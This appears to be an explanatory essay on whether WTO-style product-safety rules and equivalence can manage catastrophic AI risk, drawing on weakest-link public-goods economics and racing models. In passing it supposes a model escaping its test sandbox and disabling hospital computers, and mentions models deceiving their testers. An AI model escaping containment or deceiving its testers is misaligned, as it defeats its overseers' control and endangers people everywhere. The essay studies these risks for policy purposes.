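# Catastrophic AI Risk Across Borders and the Limits of Import-Based Product Rules

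## How product-safety rules protect importing countries

Product-safety law sets the conditions that goods such as food, toys, cars and electrical appliances must meet before anyone may sell them in a country. Each state writes its own conditions, so a manufacturer who exports to twenty countries may face twenty sets of them, and a good part of international trade law deals with the resulting friction. Most product-safety law is older than any AI system now on sale, but governments have recently begun to extend this kind of law to AI. Their concerns include frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time, and catastrophic risk, which is the risk of mass deaths or of lasting damage to many countries at once. Whether rules designed for imported goods can deal with catastrophic risk depends on the assumptions behind them about how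 harm crosses borders.

### Harmonisation, equivalence and mutual recognition

Two 1994 World Trade Organization (WTO) treaties govern most of the field. The *Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures* (SPS Agreement) covers pests, diseases and contaminated food, and the *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* (TBT Agreement) covers technical rules for all other purposes and products. Both accept that a state may protect life and health at home, but try to limit what this costs exporters. Roberto Azevêdo, then the WTO's Director-General, wrote in his foreword to the WTO's *Facilitating trade through regulatory cooperation* (2019) that national rules differ sometimes because societies want different things and sometimes because regulators have worked in isolation from one another. Differences that arise from regulators working in isolation are mostly wasteful.

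States have three ways to reduce the cost of differing national rules. One is harmonisation, in which they adopt a common rule. For food, the common text usually comes from the Codex Alimentarius Commission, an international body that writes standards for additives, pesticide residues and contaminants. The SPS and TBT Agreements both oblige states to base their rules on international standards where these exist, but both allow exceptions. Under the SPS Agreement, a state may demand more protection than the international standard gives if it has a scientific justification, or if a proper risk assessment has led it to choose a higher level. If a state follows the standard, its rule is presumed to be consistent with the treaty.

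Under equivalence, an importing state accepts that another state's rules, though different from its own, give consumers in the importing state the protection it requires. The importing state compares results, and the exporter may use any method that achieves them.

Mutual recognition is an agreement by which states accept each other's tests, certificates or rules for goods they trade. Often the agreement covers only the tests. For example, a factory that makes electric kettles for export may have to send samples to a laboratory in the importing country. With mutual recognition, it can use a certificate from a local laboratory instead, although the kettles must still meet the importing country's insulation rule. Article 6 of the TBT Agreement encourages states to negotiate such agreements, and lets them first satisfy themselves that the foreign laboratories are competent and likely to remain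 so. Where an agreement also covers the rules themselves, it amounts to equivalence in treaty form.

### What the treaties require

Article 2.7 of the TBT Agreement obliges governments to "give positive consideration" to accepting foreign technical regulations as equivalent, provided they are satisfied that these "adequately fulfil the objectives of their own regulations". This duty is weak because a government need only consider the request, and it decides for itself whether the foreign rules meet its own objectives. Article 7.6 of the UK government's *UK-India CETA Chapter 7 Technical Barriers to Trade*, part of a recent trade agreement, repeats the formula almost word for word.

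Article 4.1 of the SPS Agreement is worded more strongly. An importing member "shall accept" an exporting member's measures as equivalent if the exporting member "objectively demonstrates" that they achieve the importing member's "appropriate level of sanitary or phytosanitary protection", the treaty's term for the amount of risk a state has decided to tolerate. The exporting member must also give the importing member reasonable access for inspection and testing.

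In practice Article 4.1 has done little. Delev and Greaves Siew (2024), in *The Right to Refuse Equivalence of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures*, count only thirty-six decisions to recognise equivalence since 1995, and eleven formal notifications of such decisions to the WTO committee in charge. They think the main cause is the structure of the obligation, since the exporter carries the burden of proof and the two regulators may disagree about what counts as proof. They accept that the burden of paperwork and scientific proof, which others have blamed and which weighs most on poorer exporters, also matters. They read the article as giving importing states a right to refuse until the exporter has met the burden of proof, and find that regulators use this right most where they have little trust in their foreign counterparts.

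Lawyers disagree about how the article applies when a government announces a very strict level of protection that its own domestic measures fail to reach. An exporter could match or beat those measures and still fall short of the announced level. Some lawyers read a ruling of the WTO's Appellate Body, in a case about Australian restrictions on salmon, as allowing the importing state to refuse the goods for that reason. Delev and Greaves Siew argue from the treaty's purpose, the WTO committee's guidance and the negotiating history that the exporter need only do as well as the importing state's measures do in practice. Their reading seems better, because the other would let a state exclude foreign goods by announcing a standard that it does not meet at home.

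Thirty-six decisions in almost thirty years is a poor result for exporters, but it hardly matters for the safety of people in the importing country. A state that refuses a request keeps whatever protection it had before and at worst loses some trade.

### An example: chicken

Suppose country A exports chicken to country B. *Salmonella*, a bacterium that causes food poisoning, is common in poultry, so B requires slaughterhouses to rinse carcasses in a disinfectant and allows *Salmonella* on no more than one carcass in a hundred. A does not require the rinse, but it requires farmers to vaccinate and test their flocks and slaughterhouses to chill the meat quickly.

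When a bad food shipment reaches B, the importing country, the people who fall ill are those in B who ate it. The SPS Agreement counts a measure as sanitary or phytosanitary only if it protects life or health, or prevents other damage, "within the territory of the Member" that adopts it. *The Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures Agreement*, the WTO secretariat's introduction for the general public, likewise presents the problem as supplying "your country's consumers" with food that is safe by the standards the country considers appropriate.

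B sets the level of protection. It may choose one in a hundred or one in a thousand, and A has no vote. But B must base its measures on a risk assessment, and it may not restrict trade more than its chosen level requires. Nor may it discriminate arbitrarily, for instance by holding A's chicken to a standard that its own farmers do not have to meet. Where the scientific evidence is insufficient, B may act provisionally while it looks for more.

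When A asks for equivalence, B examines the evidence that A's method works, such as several years of test results from A's slaughterhouses, and B's inspectors may visit the slaughterhouses. If the results show that no more than one carcass in a hundred is contaminated, B must accept the chicken, whether or not it was rinsed. After that, B can still sample shipments as they arrive, as long as its requirements are reasonable and it treats imported meat no worse than domestic meat. Shipments that fail are sent back or incinerated.

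B does not need to judge the chicken that A's own citizens eat, or the chicken that A sells to some country C. If A's inspectors become careless about meat for the home market, they create a public health problem in A but not in B. Similarly, a badly insulated kettle shocks the person who plugs it in, so a country that has kept such kettles out of its shops has dealt with most of the danger.

### The four assumptions

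This arrangement lets every state choose its own level of safety, and lets nearly all of them trade anyway. It works because of four assumptions, which are so natural for chicken and kettles that nobody needs to state them:

- Harm travels with the good.
- The harm falls on the country that buys the good.
- Refusing the good prevents the harm.
- One country's laxity leaves other countries unharmed.

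The last assumption mostly follows from the others. If harm can reach B only inside a shipment, and B can turn the shipment away, then A's carelessness is no threat to B. So if the first assumption fails, the last may fail too. When harm can leave a country by routes other than trade in goods, careless regulation there can affect people who never bought anything from it. In the extreme case, the least careful country's effort determines how safe everyone is, and safety becomes what economists call a weakest-link good.

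Even in farm trade, these assumptions hold only approximately. Insect pests can fly over a land border, and infected cattle can walk across it, without any trade taking place. The SPS Agreement takes this into account. It covers the "entry, establishment or spread" of pests and diseases, and it requires states to recognise disease-free areas, which may need surveillance and buffer zones to stay that way. A country with a careless neighbour has to spend more on these measures, but it can still guard its border and can usually detect the pests and diseases it is trying to keep out.

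Unlike the SPS Agreement, the TBT Agreement does not refer to a member's own territory when it lists legitimate objectives, which include national security and environmental protection. A government could therefore argue that a technical regulation may aim at harm that arises elsewhere. How far it may go is controversial, especially for process rules, which make market access depend on how a good was made rather than on its physical properties. Ordinarily, though, regulators applying the treaty consider what a product about to enter their market might do there.

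### From training to release

A frontier model is a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, plus the software that runs it. It goes through four stages: training, testing, internal deployment and release. These stages often overlap, as when developers test a model while still training it or train it further after release.

A developer trains a model by adjusting its weights over weeks or months on thousands of specialised chips. The model first learns to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of writing. It then attempts tasks, a grading procedure scores its attempts, and the training software shifts the weights towards whatever scored well. In many of these tasks the model writes and runs programs or operates a web browser, so it is already acting on computers during training. Developers try to confine it to a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment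 from which its actions should not reach outside systems.

The developer's staff, sometimes with outside evaluators, test what the model can do and how it behaves. Among other things, they look for dangerous abilities, such as finding security holes in software or giving useful help with a biological weapon. To test some abilities, such as breaking into a computer network, they have to let the model try, and they rely on the sandbox to keep the attempt harmless.

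Internal deployment is a developer's use of its own model inside the company. Employees may have the model write code, run experiments or help build its successor. This can go on for months, and the company may decide never to release the model.

Developers release models in one of two ways. With paid access, the weights stay on servers the developer controls, and customers send requests over the internet and receive answers. With open weights, the developer publishes the parameters so that anyone can run and modify the model, and the developer cannot recall the copies afterwards.

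Another country imports a model only when the developer releases it. Release is also when the developer places the model on the market, meaning that it supplies the model in a jurisdiction for the first time, which triggers most product law. Before then, a company may move weights between its own data centres in different countries, but this does not supply the model to anyone. A foreign regulator has no shipment to sample and no application to examine during training, testing and internal deployment.

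The analogy between AI systems and goods is imperfect even at release. Da Fonseca Azevedo (2025), in *From Transparency to Standards*, points out that the TBT Agreement applies only to goods, and a customer who pays for answers from a remote server seems to be buying a service. Governments nevertheless already use the TBT process for AI law, as they do for goods. The European Union notified its draft AI Act, a general law on AI systems, to the WTO's TBT committee in 2021, and the draft later became the subject of a formal trade concern between the EU and China. Da Fonseca Azevedo reports that members had notified more than 500 measures on digital products of all kinds by June 2025. She thinks the AI Act could count as a technical regulation, though she has some doubt about whether its risk categories describe characteristics of a product.

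For many AI harms those tools look adequate. If a chatbot gives a user in Brazil bad medical advice, the harm falls on that user, and Brazil can largely keep such harm out by refusing or regulating the chatbot on its own territory. This is contained harm, and all four assumptions roughly hold for it. But if a model under test in another country escaped from its sandbox and disabled hospital computers around the world, Brazilian hospitals would be as exposed as any others, whether or not Brazil had ever admitted the product. This is spilling harm, and the arrangement that protects B from A's chicken does not obviously protect against it.

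If the four assumptions hold for catastrophic AI risk, equivalence would need only some adaptation to a new and unusual product, and a country could leave its trading partners to regulate AI as they saw fit. If some of them fail, a regulator that grants equivalence will have established that the foreign models on sale to its citizens are as safe as its own rules would make them. But it will have learned nothing about the foreign models that are not on sale, and refusing equivalence would do nothing about those either.

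## Economic theory: when the least careful country sets everyone's safety

Safety from harm that crosses borders is a public good in economics, because one country can benefit from it without reducing the benefit to others, and no country can be excluded from it. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, gives a stable climate, the eradication of diseases and a low risk of world war as examples. Protection from unsafe chicken is different, because an importing country can provide it to its own citizens alone.

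Governments and markets tend to supply too little of a public good because whoever pays for it gets only part of the benefit. The size of the shortage and who is responsible for it depend on how countries' efforts combine.

### Three aggregation rules

Economists traditionally assumed that countries' efforts add up. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, showed that adding is only one of several possible aggregation rules, which turn each country's separate effort into the total safety that all enjoy. Here x₁, x₂ and so on are the countries' efforts, and X is the resulting level of safety.

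- **Summation:** X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ. A tonne of carbon dioxide that one country does not emit helps the climate as much as a tonne that any other country does not emit.
- **Weakest link:** X = min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ). Hirshleifer's example, which Arce and Sandler (2001), in *Transnational public goods*, retell, is a dike around a circular island. The sea comes in at the lowest stretch, however high the rest may be.
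- **Best shot:** X = max(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ). If several laboratories look for the same vaccine, everyone benefits from the most successful one.

Suppose three countries, A, B and C, each choose an effort between 0 and 10, and each unit of effort costs the country making it 1.

Under summation, suppose each unit of total effort is worth 0.5 to each country. A country that contributes a unit gives up 1 and gets back 0.5, so it does best by contributing nothing, whatever the others do. A, B and C therefore all contribute nothing, even though each unit is worth 1.5 to the three together. If each contributed 10, each would give up 10 and receive 15. This is the free-rider problem, and A cannot solve it by setting a good example, because B and C would benefit from A's contribution and still give nothing.

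Under the minimum rule, suppose each unit of the common level is worth 2 to each country. If all three choose 6, each receives 12, spends 6 and is left with 6. If A alone goes up to 7, the minimum stays at 6, so A spends an extra unit and gains nothing. If A alone goes down to 5, it saves 1 but loses 2. No country gains by changing its own effort alone, so 6 is an equilibrium. The same argument works for any other common level, including 0 and 10, although all three are much better off at 10 than at 0.

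The level of care countries reach depends on what they expect of one another. Suppose each country must choose a level of either 10 or 0. A country that chooses 10 gains 10 if all the others do the same and loses 10 if any does not, so it should choose 10 only if it thinks the chance that all the others will is above one half. If it is 90 percent sure of each of two other countries, that chance is 81 percent and it should choose 10. If it is equally sure of each of nineteen others, the chance is about 14 percent. Hirshleifer expected countries to settle on the highest equilibrium because they all prefer it, but *Weak links, good shots and other public good games* (Cornes and Hartley, 2007) notes that laboratory evidence has not supported this.

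Under the best-shot rule, suppose each unit of the highest effort is worth 2 to each country. If A contributes 10, it is left with 10, while B and C each receive 20 without contributing. Neither has a reason to add anything. But if nobody else acts, any of the three would rather contribute than receive no benefit. So there are three equilibria, in each of which one country acts and the other two do not, and every country prefers the equilibria in which another country acts.

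Hirshleifer found that, compared with summation, the shortage tends to be milder under the minimum rule and worse under the best-shot rule. Under the minimum rule, a country cannot free-ride because cutting its effort lowers its own safety. In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, a paper about jointly maintained computer systems, Varian proves that if all participants have the same costs and benefits, their best equilibrium is the level of effort they would choose jointly, however many they are. Under the best-shot rule, the country that acts considers only its own benefit. If the vaccine in the example were worth 0.5 per unit to each country instead of 2, no country would pay 1 for it, although it would be worth 1.5 to the three together.

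### Weaker links

Few real problems follow the minimum rule exactly. Usually effort above the lowest still does some good, though less than the same effort by the country at the bottom. Economists call such cases weaker-link goods. In a correction to his article, Hirshleifer (1985) suggested ranking the efforts from smallest to largest and adding them up with declining weights. The result is summation if all the weights are 1, and the minimum rule if the smallest effort has weight 1 and the others 0.

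Cornes and Hartley use a more flexible formula:

X = (β₁x₁^ρ + β₂x₂^ρ + … + βₙxₙ^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The βs are weights, and ρ determines how far one country's effort can replace another's. With ρ = 1 and all weights equal to 1, the formula is the sum. It approaches the minimum as ρ falls towards minus infinity and the maximum as ρ rises towards plus infinity.

With ρ = −1, weights of one third, and efforts of 1, 4 and 4, the level of safety is 2. If the careless country raises its effort from 1 to 2, the level rises to 3. If one of the careful countries instead raises its effort from 4 to 5, the level rises only to about 2.07, a gain less than a tenth as large.

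For weaker-link goods, and generally for ρ below 1, Cornes and Hartley prove under fairly mild assumptions that there is only one equilibrium, which removes the problem of choosing among many. But when countries are identical and the formula approaches the minimum rule, the equilibrium approaches a level below the best one those countries could agree on, and that level falls as countries are added. In one of their examples, where each country has an income of 12, the best common level is 6, but three countries reach only 3 and eleven reach only 1. This happens because, among n countries, one that raises its effort slightly above the others' raises the common level by only about 1/n as much. With eleven countries, it therefore spends about eleven times as much for each unit of safety.

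### Unequal countries

Countries differ in how much safety they want. Suppose a unit of common safety is worth 2 to country A, 6 to B and 10 to C, and an effort of x costs x²/2, so each further unit costs more than the last. If each country could set the level for all three, A would choose 2, B 6 and C 10.

Under the minimum rule, A's preferred level of 2 sets everyone's safety. As Hirshleifer explains in his correction, a country like A will contribute only up to a maximum, however much the others do, and the others have no reason to go beyond it. So B and C cut back to 2, which leaves A with 2, B with 10 and C with 18, or 30 in all. If C contributed its own ideal of 10, it would pay 50, still receive only 20, and be no safer.

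C would do better to spend its money on changing what A does. At a common level of 6, B would be left with 18 and C with 42, but A would be left with −6. A would not choose that level voluntarily, but if C paid it 9, A would end up with 3 and C with 33, and both would be better off than at level 2. C could also send equipment or expertise that makes safety cheaper for A. If A's costs fell to a third, A would choose 6 on its own. Barbieri and Malueg (2019), in *On the voluntary provision of "weakest‐link" public goods*, studied a model in which each participant is uncertain about the others' costs, and found that improving even one participant's cost prospects benefits everybody. They also found cases in which transferring technology achieves nothing.

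### Treaties under the minimum rule

Sovereign states can leave treaties, so economists ask which treaties are stable, meaning that no member would gain by leaving and no outsider by joining. Caparrós and Finus (2020), in *Public good agreements under the weakest‐link technology*, answered this for the minimum rule. Identical countries do not need a treaty if they coordinate on the best equilibrium. Unequal countries do need one, but without payments between members, no treaty that raises the level of safety is stable, because it has to include the country that wants the least safety, and that country would be better off outside.

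If countries can pay each other, at least one effective treaty is always stable. In the example, a treaty of all three countries at level 6 leaves them with a total of 54. If A left, the level would return to 2 and A would have 2. If B left, the other two would still agree on 6 and B would have 18. If C left, A and B would agree on 4 and C would have 32. These add up to 52, so 54 is enough to keep everyone in, but only if C pays A between 8 and 10.

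Caparrós and Finus (2020), in *The Corona-Pandemic*, applied these results to COVID-19 and discussed which kinds of inequality between countries help make treaties stable. A treaty is most likely to be stable if most countries want about the same moderate level and one or two want much more. Those one or two pay the rest, and the treaty collapses if any country leaves, which deters leaving. Unfortunately, the distributions of interests that make treaties stable tend to be those in which countries gain little from them.

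Both parts of this hold when the example has ten countries. With nine countries like A and one like C, the best common level is 2.8 instead of 2. A treaty that reaches it is stable but raises the total by only about 9 percent. With nine like C and one like A, the best level is 9.2, and the total rises from 164 to 423, but the treaty is unstable. The nine must together pay A about 26, or 2.9 each. If one of them leaves, it saves its 2.9 and loses less than 0.1, because the level falls only to 9.1.

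The second case is close to the usual picture of AI risk, in which most governments would like developers to be careful and one or a few would not. It suggests that the careful governments might fail to agree on who should compensate the careless one, even when all of them would gain a great deal from its cooperation. Caparrós and Finus had in mind rich countries that help poor ones control a virus, whereas a state that hosts frontier developers is unlikely to be poor. Where rivalry between developers is part of the reason for its laxity, the compensation needed to secure its cooperation could be very large.

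### Disease eradication

The best-known real example of the minimum rule is disease eradication, because a disease is eradicated only when every country has eliminated it. Under the minimum rule, equal countries need only coordinate. Barrett (2003) combined epidemiology with game theory to find out whether coordination is also enough for eradication. He concluded that it is not always enough, even when eradication is worth more to the world than it costs, and that eradication will generally require strong international institutions.

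The New Republic's *Disease Eradication and the Role of International Organizations* quotes Barrett on the last country where a disease persists. As other countries eliminate the disease, fewer infections arrive from abroad, and elimination becomes less attractive to the one country whose effort now matters most. Smallpox eradication succeeded, but the World Health Organization almost voted down its modest initial funding. Caparrós and Finus point out that polio has taken longer. Two of the three types of wild poliovirus were gone by 2020, but the third had survived many years of effort.

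AI is a harder problem than smallpox in one respect. Once a disease is eradicated, countries can stop vaccinating and keep the benefit for good. Restraint in AI development has no such end point, since a developer that has been careful for ten years can still cause a disaster in the eleventh.

### Is AI safety a weakest-link good?

Blomquist and colleagues, from universities and research institutes in Britain, China and elsewhere, say that AI safety involves weakest-link, summation and best-shot problems. They include weakest-link problems because unsafe development anywhere could create risks for everyone, much as a disease can arise in one place and cross borders. This is true, but it is equally true when each country's risks add to a total, so it does not establish the minimum rule, under which the least careful country sets everyone's safety.

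Suppose that each developer i has a probability pᵢ of causing a worldwide disaster over some period, and that these disasters are independent of one another. The probability of at least one disaster is

P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

When the probabilities are small, this is close to their sum. It is not a minimum. The following table applies the formula to ten similar developers and one careless one, using invented probabilities because nobody knows the real ones.

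| Risk from each of the ten | Risk from the careless one | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5% | 5.9% |
| 0 (all ten stop) | 5% | 5.0% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| 1% | 5% | 14.1% |
| 1% | 0 (it stops) | 9.6% |
| 5% | 5% | 43.1% |

In the top row, the careless developer accounts for nearly all the risk. If the other ten closed, the total would fall only from about 6 percent to 5, but if the careless one became as careful as the rest, the total would fall to about 1.1. "Weakest link" is a fair approximation here. When the ten are at 1 percent each, the total is about 14 percent, and together they matter more than the careless one, because removing the ten would leave 5 percent and removing the careless one would leave 9.6. So the approximation is good when one developer's risk is much larger than the others' combined risk. Whether this is true of AI depends on how many developers there are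 and how much they differ.

Even when the minimum rule is a good approximation, it is dangerous to draw the usual conclusion that careful countries may as well cut back to match the careless one because their extra effort achieves nothing. The last row of the table shows that if the ten careful developers did so, the total risk would rise from about 6 percent to 43 percent. When risks are independent, a careful developer's caution almost always reduces the total risk, but most of the benefit goes to other countries, which brings back the free-rider problem of summation.

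The independence assumption can fail because developers use similar methods and might all overlook the same flaw. In the extreme case, anything that caused a disaster at a careful developer would also cause one at the least careful developer. Total risk would then equal the largest individual risk, and the minimum rule would hold exactly. Real risks probably lie somewhere between this case and independence. Disasters could also interact in other ways, for example if a small accident at one company frightened the others into being more careful.

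Only developers able to cause the harm count toward the minimum or the sum. A country with no AI law adds no risk if nobody there can train or run a dangerous model, whereas an island's dike must hold along the whole coast. This makes AI risk easier to control than a disease is to eradicate, because eradication needs every country. Few countries have capable developers so far, but that could change. If a company publishes the weights of a dangerous model, or thieves copy them, anyone with enough computing power to run it becomes able to cause the harm. Developers can also move, and a country that nobody worries about today could attract them because it has no rules.

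### Restraint, research and monitoring

AI safety consists of many tasks, and they do not all follow the same rule. Restraint comes closest to the minimum rule. It includes keeping a model inside its sandbox during tests and not training a model that the developer could not control. Each developer has to do these things itself, and nobody else's restraint makes up for a developer that fails to.

Safety research is closest to a best-shot good. A reliable way to detect that a model is deceiving its testers, for example, has to be invented only once. Blomquist and colleagues place formal verification (mathematical proof that a program behaves as specified) and methods of making models more robust in this category. Second-best work still has some value, just as the world benefited from having two polio vaccines. Arce and Sandler would therefore call safety research a better-shot good, the counterpart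 of a weaker-link good.

However, a method protects nobody until developers use it, and the careless developer may be the last to do so. If ten out of eleven companies install a perfect sandbox, the eleventh is as dangerous as before. The developer that invents the method may also want to keep it secret. Blomquist and colleagues describe a "safety-capability paradox", in which research that makes models safer also helps people build more powerful ones. Their main example is techniques for understanding a model's inner workings. A government that fears its rivals will hesitate to share such techniques, even though the rivals may need them most.

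Inventing defensive tools, such as programs that find and repair security holes, is also close to a best-shot problem. But they too must be installed, and a hospital that does not install a repair remains exposed.

Monitoring is partly a better-shot good and partly a weakest-link good. Arce and Sandler class treaty verification as better-shot, which fits the work that one capable state can do from outside, such as finding large data centres by satellite and telling everyone else. But satellites cannot show what a company is training or whether its sandbox works. Checking that requires inspectors or staff on site, and the host state has to let them in. This is presumably why Blomquist and colleagues, who want monitoring wherever developers build or deploy AI, list it under the weakest link. If ten states admit inspectors and one refuses, there are no inspectors where they are most needed.

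Writing common standards for safety tests comes closest to summation, because many countries can contribute expertise and each contribution improves the result a little. Blomquist and colleagues compare this with phasing out the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, which needed broad participation from both the countries that made them and those that bought them.

### Could one strong defender protect everyone?

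Optimists about defence may object that restraint matters less than this suggests. A state or company with much better AI than anyone else could find security holes before attackers did, detect dangerous models on the internet and shut them down, and perhaps develop vaccines very quickly. Safety would then be a best-shot good, which depends on the most capable actor rather than the least careful one.

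A simple model in Varian's paper supports this to some extent. A defender and an attacker each choose how much effort to make, and the chance that the system fails depends on the difference between the two efforts. If the defender's cost of effort is smaller relative to its potential loss than the attacker's is relative to his potential gain, the attacker gives up and the defender does just enough to keep him away. A rich state with excellent AI models and a great deal to lose might well be in that position against computer attacks.

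Good defence reduces the total risk without changing where it comes from. If a defender could stop half of all disasters, whichever developer they began with, the 5.9 percent in the table would become about 3 percent, and the careless developer would still account for most of it. To make that developer irrelevant, the defender would have to stop nearly every disaster. It would also have to protect places it does not control, such as hospitals in other countries that are slow to install software fixes. It would presumably need very capable models of its own, so it would be one of the developers whose training could go wrong.

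Incentives are a further problem. Hirshleifer's result about best-shot goods implies that the defender will do only what is worthwhile for itself, which may be much less than the world needs. Other countries would have to trust it to defend them as carefully as its own territory. Defence is worth funding, and for some harms it may be the cheapest protection available, but it does not remove the need to care how other countries' developers behave.

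### What follows for equivalence

Equivalence works for contained harm because the importing state's protection depends on what it lets in. Suppose a state hosts no frontier developer and faces the total risk in the top row of the table, about 6 percent. It can refuse the careless developer's model, or admit only models that meet the strictest standard in the world. Its citizens may then get fewer wrong medical answers, but if the danger arises during training and testing, its risk from spilling harm is still about 6 percent.

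A state that hosts one of the ten careful developers can do slightly better. If it makes that developer ten times safer, cutting its risk from 0.1 percent to 0.01 percent, the total falls only from 5.95 percent to 5.86 percent, and every country shares the benefit. Making the careless developer just twice as safe, from 5 percent to 2.5 percent, would bring the total down to about 3.5 percent. If the careful state could achieve this through payment, equipment or pressure, it would reduce its own risk far more than by making another improvement at home.

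Refusing the careless country's products could put pressure on its developer. If the refusing countries buy enough, the developer may change how it trains its models so it can sell to them, or it may earn less and train more slowly. But this pressure improves safety only by changing the developer's conduct, and a developer that can do without those customers, or doesn't intend to sell the model, has no reason to change. The developer also has no reason to change its training if countries refuse products based only on how the finished model behaves.

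Stricter rules at home can increase the risk. Blomquist and colleagues warn of "regulatory flight", in which developers move to places with lighter rules. If one of the ten careful developers moved abroad to escape a new requirement, and this raised its risk from 0.1 percent to 1 percent, the total risk would rise from 5.9 percent to 6.8 percent. The state that passed the stricter rule would be more exposed than before, even if it refused to let that developer sell to its citizens.

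## Formal models: what competition does to shared safety

Hirshleifer's result that free-riding is mild under the minimum rule assumes that a country which makes less effort gains only what it saves. An AI developer may also get ahead of its rivals by being careless. If a company lets its model act on computers with fewer restrictions, the model may become more useful and win customers, or give the company's government a military lead. Restraint would protect everyone, but it would lower the company's chance of winning.

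*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) splits the incentive to race into three parts, which are discounting of the future, the danger a developer imposes on others, and the contest for the prize. The free-rider problem concerns the danger to others, and several economists and political scientists have modelled what happens when developers also compete for a prize.

### Restraint when there is a prize

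*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models N players, which could be firms or states, each developing its own version of the same risky technology. Player i chooses a number xᵢ that measures how much it allows the technology to do, so a high xᵢ means little restraint. Loosening restraint carries no direct penalty.

The technology causes a disaster that hits every player if x exceeds a threshold, but nobody knows what that threshold is. F(x) is the probability that the threshold is no higher than x. Under the minimum rule, if the least restrained player chooses x, the probability of disaster is F(x), whatever the others do.

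If there is no disaster, the players compete for a prize, and player i wins with probability

xᵢ^α / (x₁^α + x₂^α + … + x_N^α)

The exponent α measures how much an advantage counts. When α is close to 0, all players have about the same chance of winning, and when it is very large, the strongest player almost certainly wins. A player receives π if it wins, 0 if it loses and −1 in a disaster, so π = 0.1 means that a disaster is ten times as bad as victory is good. Players may have different values of π.

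Suppose two players have chosen the same x, and α is 3. If one of them cuts its x by 10 percent, its chance of winning falls from 50 percent to 42 percent. The probability of disaster does not change, because the other player's x still determines it. So a player whose x is below the highest always does better by raising it, as long as its π is above zero. In any equilibrium where players do not choose at random, they all choose the same x, even if they value victory very differently.

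Polborn recalls the physicist Arthur Compton, who wrote of his fear in 1942 that an atomic bomb might ignite the oceans. Compton thought it "Better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk the end of mankind. Someone who truly believed this would have a π of 0 and could stay behind, but with a π of 0.001 he would match the most reckless project in the world.

A common level of recklessness is an equilibrium if no player wants to depart from it alone. Nobody wants to move down alone, but somebody might want to move up. The player with the highest π has the most to gain from moving up, so that player's preferences determine which levels are equilibria, and the others' caution has no effect. Maximum recklessness is always an equilibrium, because nobody can reduce the risk alone. Polborn focuses on the safest equilibrium, which players would reach if they moved one after another.

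For a common level x below the maximum to be an equilibrium, it must satisfy

(N − 1)/N² · π/(1 + π/N) · α ≤ ε(x)

Here π is the most eager player's prize. The right side, ε(x), is the survival elasticity, the percentage by which the probability of avoiding disaster falls when x rises by 1 percent. If that probability is 0.6 at x = 100 and 0.588 at x = 101, the elasticity is 2, because 0.588 is 2 percent less than 0.6.

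The left side measures the incentive to loosen a little. The factor α(N − 1)/N² is how fast a player's chance of winning rises as it loosens, and multiplying by π turns this into a gain. The divisor 1 + π/N is what the player would lose in a disaster, which is the direct loss of 1 plus the expected prize of π/N. Players can stop loosening only where the extra danger at least matches the incentive. If α is large enough, no such point exists and every player loosens to the maximum, however small π is.

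### Two rivals or five

If π = 0.1, the left side is 1/4 × 0.1/1.05 × α, or about 0.024α, with two developers and 4/25 × 0.1/1.02 × α, or about 0.016α, with five. A single developer would have no rival to beat, so the left side would be zero and the developer would take no risk. Danger therefore appears with the second developer and declines as more join. Adding developers doesn't change how bad a disaster is for each one, but it makes a small improvement less likely to decide who wins. Polborn proves that two is the most dangerous number of developers whenever π is at most 1.

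To calculate probabilities, he assumes that risk rises linearly with x. With α = 3, his formula puts the risk of disaster at 6.7 percent for two players and 4.5 percent for five. With α = 30, the figures are 42 percent and 32 percent, although every player thinks a disaster would be ten times as bad as victory would be good.

Risk falls less steeply with the number of players than this suggests. The formula checks only small steps, and with more than two players a larger step can benefit a player even when a small one does not. Suppose five players with α = 30 have settled at a risk of 32 percent. One of them could loosen by 5 percent and raise its chance of winning from 20 percent to 52 percent, while adding only 1.6 points to the risk. That is worth doing even at π = 0.1. The players would stop only at about 38 percent, which is not much better than 42 percent.

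The ranking also depends on all versions of the technology sharing a single threshold. If each developer's version had its own, disasters would be independent. Each developer would weigh its own loosening exactly as before and stop at the same point, but the risks would accumulate. With α = 1, two players stop at 2.3 percent and five at 1.5 percent. These are the total risks under a single threshold. Under separate thresholds, the totals are 4.6 percent for two players and 7.5 percent for five, so five rivals are worse than two.

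Polborn's later work also points the other way. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a human's. In the model, splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts it towards speed and makes disaster more likely once somebody succeeds. Beyond a critical market size, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Governments therefore cannot tell from theory alone whether they should want few frontier developers or many.

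### Racing and pacing

Polborn's players choose once, whereas real developers can watch each other and react. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, ask when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without a government forcing them to. They start from a September 2026 call by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, for the industry to slow frontier AI development so that safety work can catch up.

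Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and can change it at any time. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research and institutional preparedness, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while both firms are at or below the threshold. Once the more capable firm exceeds it, disaster can happen at any moment, and the hazard rate (the chance of disaster per unit of time) rises or stays the same as that firm's distance above the threshold grows. A firm that pauses above the threshold remains dangerous until the threshold catches up.

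A disaster ends both firms' profits for good. Until then, each firm's profit grows with its own capability at rate a and shrinks with its rival's at a smaller rate b. The firms can race forever or pace, which means moving along the threshold at speed g without risk.

Whether the firms race or pace depends on the effective hazard, the constant hazard rate that would make racing from the threshold as valuable as it is under the actual, possibly rising, hazard. Fudenberg and Koh compare it with two cutoffs. The lower one, (1 − g)(a − b), is the extra profit growth each firm gains if both race instead of pacing. The upper one, (1 − g)a, is the growth a firm gives up by pacing when its rival's speed stays the same. It is larger because a firm that slows alone doesn't benefit from its rival slowing too.

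With invented annual rates of a = 0.4 and b = 0.3, and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 5 percent and 20 percent a year:

- Below 5 percent, racing is an equilibrium and lasting restraint is not.
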